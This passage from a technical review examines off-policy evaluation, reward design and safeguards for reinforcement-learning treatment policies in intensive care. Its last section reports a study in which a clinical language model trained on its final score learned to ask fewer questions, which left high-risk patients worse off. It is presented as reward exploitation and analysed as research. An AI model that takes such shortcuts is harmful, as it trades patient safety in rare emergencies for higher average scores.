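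The adjustment also uses only each patient's condition at the start. If a patient gets worse on the second day, her doctor raises the doses, so her treatment moves away from a low-dose policy, and she is also more likely to die. Adjusting for her initial SOFA score does not remove this association between departing from the policy and dying.

### Reweighting recorded patients

*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate directly what would happen under the new policy. Its most common form, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment the new policy $\pi$ would have been more likely to choose than the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$:

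$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Ordinary importance sampling adds up the weighted returns and divides by the number of patients. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In an example with ten similar patients, each patient needs one treatment decision, and the return is +1 for survival and −1 for death. Clinicians give a high dose with probability 0.2, and the new policy would give it with probability 0.6. A patient on the high dose therefore has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and one on the low dose has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Three patients received the high dose and all survived, while seven received the low dose and five survived. The weighted returns add up to 10.5. Ordinary importance sampling divides this by the ten patients and gives 1.05, which is impossible because no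 return can exceed 1. Weighted importance sampling divides it by the sum of the weights, 12.5, and gives 0.84.

The more stable version is biased. With only one recorded patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return under the clinicians' treatment. The bias shrinks as the number of patients grows, but Xu and colleagues are wrong to describe the method as unbiased. Neither version corrects for signs of severity that influenced doctors but are missing from the state.

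The *effective sample size* shows how many equally weighted patients would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 5.4 out of ten. It falls quickly as stays get longer, because the weights for each decision multiply. With 18 such decisions, a stay's weight could range from about 0.000004 to 387 million.

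The problem is worse for a policy that recommends exactly one treatment at each step, because a single disagreement with the clinicians makes a patient's weight zero. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, 167 patients had nonzero weight.

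The few patients who remain can be unrepresentative in a way that favours a bad policy. Under one weighted estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy, because the only patients who received no fluids or vasopressors throughout their stay were the least ill, and most of them survived.

*Doubly robust* estimators add a fitted model to fill the gaps. Let $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ be the model's predictions and $\rho_t$ the ratio of probabilities at a single step. The estimate for a patient, calculated backwards from the last step, is

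$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big[r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

If a policy recommends a single treatment and the clinician chose a different one at step $t$, $\rho_t$ is zero and only the model's prediction remains. If they disagree at the first step, the patient's actual outcome contributes nothing to the estimate. Raghu and colleagues used this method and estimated a higher value for their policy than for clinicians, but they warn that the estimate is only as accurate as the model.

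Such models can greatly overestimate a policy's value. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, the reward was 100 for survival and -100 for death, and the discount factor was 0.95, so a cohort with an average stay of 13 steps and no deaths would have a value of about 51. The model's estimate of the learned policy's value was about 70. To reach 70, every patient would have to survive and leave after about seven steps.

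These problems are smaller for a policy that gives some probability to several treatments, because more patients then have nonzero weight. Gottesman and colleagues also point out that a doctor could use her own judgement to choose among several recommendations.

### Comparing policies trained on different rewards

Scoring each policy with the reward it was trained on can't show whether one reward is better than another, even if the returns are estimated perfectly. Putting the rewards on the same scale doesn't solve this, because a reward that is easy to collect still gives high returns. For example, a reward of 1 for every measured temperature would give nearly every policy an excellent score.

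Tan and colleagues use this argument to justify their regression, but researchers can more simply train the policies on different rewards and then score all of them on the same outcome, such as survival. The estimates would still be imprecise, but they would be comparable.

Xu and colleagues instead score each policy with their separate DeepSeek-R1 reward, which was not used in training. A sepsis policy trained on a reward based only on SOFA scored −13.12, close to medR's −12.37, with overlapping 95 per cent intervals. The policy trained on mortality scored −45.34, not far above the clinicians' −54.50.

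Scoring every policy with the same reward makes the scores comparable, but that reward could be wrong. Suppose the DeepSeek-R1 reward favours normal laboratory values and low doses. It would then give high scores to policies trained on a similar reward, including medR, and a low score to one trained on survival, even if that policy saved more patients. Language models may well make similar choices when they write medical rewards, so a reward written by a different model isn't necessarily independent. The scoring reward should first pass the same checks as any other reward, starting with whether it gives survivors higher totals than patients who died.

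Xu and colleagues describe medR's scores as 77.3 per cent higher than the clinicians' in sepsis, 66.7 per cent in ventilation and 60.3 per cent in dialysis. These percentages have no clinical meaning because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every patient's return would change the sepsis figure to 93 per cent without changing any treatment.

The estimates may also rest on few patients. The sepsis records have up to 72 hourly steps, and the medR policy chose the same combination of doses as the clinicians at only 27.7 per cent of survivors' steps. If agreement at each step were independent, the probability that a patient matched at all 72 steps would be about $10^{-40}$. But matches cluster, because doses often stay the same for hours, and a policy that spreads its probability over several doses doesn't need a perfect match. The weights are still likely to be very uneven.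 Resampling the patients can then give a misleadingly narrow interval, because resampling can't add the kinds of patients that are missing.

### Changing the weights in the reward

Roggeveen and colleagues test whether a policy still looks good when the goals change slightly. Their reward has an intermediate part, based on oxygenation and removal of carbon dioxide, and a final part, based on mortality and length of stay. They trained policies with six relative weights for the two parts, from 0.25 to 8, and evaluated each policy under the other five weights. They call this *cross off-policy evaluation*.

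Researchers used data from 1,118 intensive-care admissions in the Netherlands to produce 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 performed well at first. Cross-evaluation showed that 44 per cent of these, about 7,600, performed poorly under other reward weights. A researcher who had used only one version of the reward could easily have chosen one of these poor policies.

A short calculation shows what kind of fault this reveals. If a weight $w$ multiplies the final part of the reward, a policy's true advantage over the clinicians is

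$$\Delta(w)=\Delta_{\text{intermediate}}+w\,\Delta_{\text{final}}$$

A policy that gains 2 points on gas exchange but loses 1 on final outcomes has an advantage of 1.75 when the weight on final outcomes is 0.25 and −6 when it is 8. The advantage changes linearly with the weight, so a policy that truly beats the clinicians at the lowest and highest weights also beats them at every weight in between. The four evaluations at intermediate weights therefore add little to this comparison, though they can help expose errors in the estimates.

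Cross-evaluation can't detect an error that all six rewards share. If better oxygenation came from a harmful ventilator setting and the harm appeared only after discharge, every version would miss it. With so few patients, some of the many thousands of policies evaluated will also look good by luck, and a lucky policy can pass under all the weights if the evaluations use the same patients.

The evaluation method can matter as much as the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied considerably with the evaluation metric and with how they set up the decision problem. In some cases, random policies beat the trained ones. If a study reports a single metric and omits a random policy, readers can't tell whether its results have these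 problems.

### Safeguards before a policy reaches patients

One safeguard is to restrict which reward functions are allowed before choosing a policy. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *admissible* if the policies it leads to don't perform much worse than past practice and can be evaluated with confidence from existing records. They applied the idea to weaning patients from ventilators.

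For example, a researcher might try ten weights for the penalty on a second intubation and train a policy with each. If three of the policies have an effective sample size above 400 and the other seven are below 30, the researcher keeps only the weights that produced those three. This avoids rewards whose effects nobody can check. But it favours rewards that reproduce current practice, and it would exclude a correct reward if the resulting policy treated patients very differently.

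Roggeveen and colleagues have clinicians examine the policy's recommendations for individual patients. They choose which decisions to review using *delta-Q*, the estimated value of the policy's treatment minus that of the clinician's. A large delta-Q may mean that the clinician missed a better treatment or that the value of the policy's treatment was overestimated. If the policy always picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, delta-Q is never negative, so it isn't evidence that the policy is better than the clinician.

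With recorded patients, a reviewer can also check only one recommendation at a time. If the policy proposes more fluid at noon and the doctor declines, the next recommendation is for a patient who did not receive the extra fluid, so the reviewer never sees what happens when the policy treats someone for two days. A simulator such as MedGym can generate these longer courses of treatment, and clinicians can check them for treatments that swing back and forth, doses that keep rising without benefit, or a patient kept just below a threshold.

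Reviewers should look most closely at the trajectories with the highest returns, because an exploited flaw in the reward would show up there. They should also see trajectories simulated under the clinicians' policy, without being told which policy produced each one. If both kinds look physiologically impossible, the problem is in the simulator. A simulator fitted to the same records also has regions where too little data supports its predictions, and a policy trained in it may learn to steer toward them.

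*Formal verification.* A solver can check a rule for every patient state in a defined range, whereas inspection covers only the cases that somebody looks at. For example, the rule might be that the policy never chooses the highest vasopressor level when mean arterial pressure is above 95 mmHg. If the policy chooses the action with the highest value estimate from a ReLU network, the solvers that prove monotonicity can also search for states that break this rule. If there are none, the policy follows the rule throughout the range. The search needs no assumptions about how patients respond to treatment.

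Proving something about outcomes does require such assumptions. Once the policy is fixed, a model with a finite number of patient states gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. The probability $x(s)$ of eventually dying then satisfies

$$x(s)=\sum_{s'}P\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)\,x(s')$$

with $x=1$ for death and $x=0$ for discharge. Suppose that under some policy a patient in shock becomes stable with probability 0.7, stays in shock with probability 0.2 and dies with probability 0.1. A stable patient goes home with probability 0.6, stays stable with probability 0.3 and returns to shock with probability 0.1. Solving the two equations gives a 14.3 per cent risk of death from shock and 2.0 per cent from the stable state.

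This result is exact for the model but may not hold for patients. If the true probability of dying from shock is 0.15 per step instead of 0.1, and the probability of staying in shock is 0.15, the risk rises to 20 per cent. A proof that fewer than 15 per cent will die would then be wrong for patients, even though its mathematics is correct. Data for estimating these probabilities are scarcest in the states where the policy departs furthest from practice, so a researcher should repeat the calculation with the least favourable values consistent with the data.

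### Agents that learn to ask too little

A policy can also go wrong even when the reward is known exactly and training uses a simulator with no missing data. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model, MedGemma-4B, on invented cases. The model starts with incomplete information, asks about individual findings and then chooses an action. Its score is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 per question. Because Murphy and Saenz designed the cases, they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions.

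| Task and training | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, rewarded for the final score | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Diagnosis, extra reward for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Prescription refills, after supervised training | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refills, then rewarded for the final score | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
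| Refills, then extra reward for informative questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

In both tasks, training on the final score raised the average score but lowered the score on high-risk cases. The best procedure for diagnosis uses 3.9 questions on average, but the trained model used fewer than two. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the best procedure was four questions followed by emergency treatment, which scored 0.83. The trained model most often used one question and then admitted the patient, which scored 0.17.

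These high-risk scores are uncertain because only two of the 60 diagnosis test cases and seven of the 60 refill test cases were high-risk. The drop in the number of questions is clearer. Murphy and Saenz describe such behaviour as exploiting the reward, but the careful procedure scores higher on average than the shortcut, so checking the reward alone would show that it favours the right behaviour. The problem arose because training made an easy improvement on common cases and did not reach the best procedure.

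The bonus for informative questions is proportional to how much each answer reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition, measured as entropy. These reductions add up to the initial entropy minus the final entropy, so the bonus is a form of shaping with a potential left over at the end. It changes the best policy, and Murphy and Saenz do not claim otherwise. In a third task, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33. With a bonus of 0.2 per unit, asking that question adds about 0.066 to the reward, which exceeds the 0.03 penalty for asking even if the answer can't affect the decision. With this bonus, the model asked 4.1 questions per case, against about 2.8 for the best procedure, and its average score fell from −0.022 to −0.091. With a bonus of 0.1, it asked 2.7.

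Murphy and Saenz also tested what happens when the training data contain few examples of the right treatment for emergencies. They trained a model on worked examples of diagnosis after removing 70 per cent of the high-risk ones. Its average score was 0.337 on 200 new cases but −0.285 on the 14 high-risk ones. For each of those 14, at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible score, so the model could still produce the right behaviour. After reinforcement learning with the bonus for informative questions, the average high-risk score rose to 0.092, but only two of the 14 cases still had an attempt that good. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to reward.
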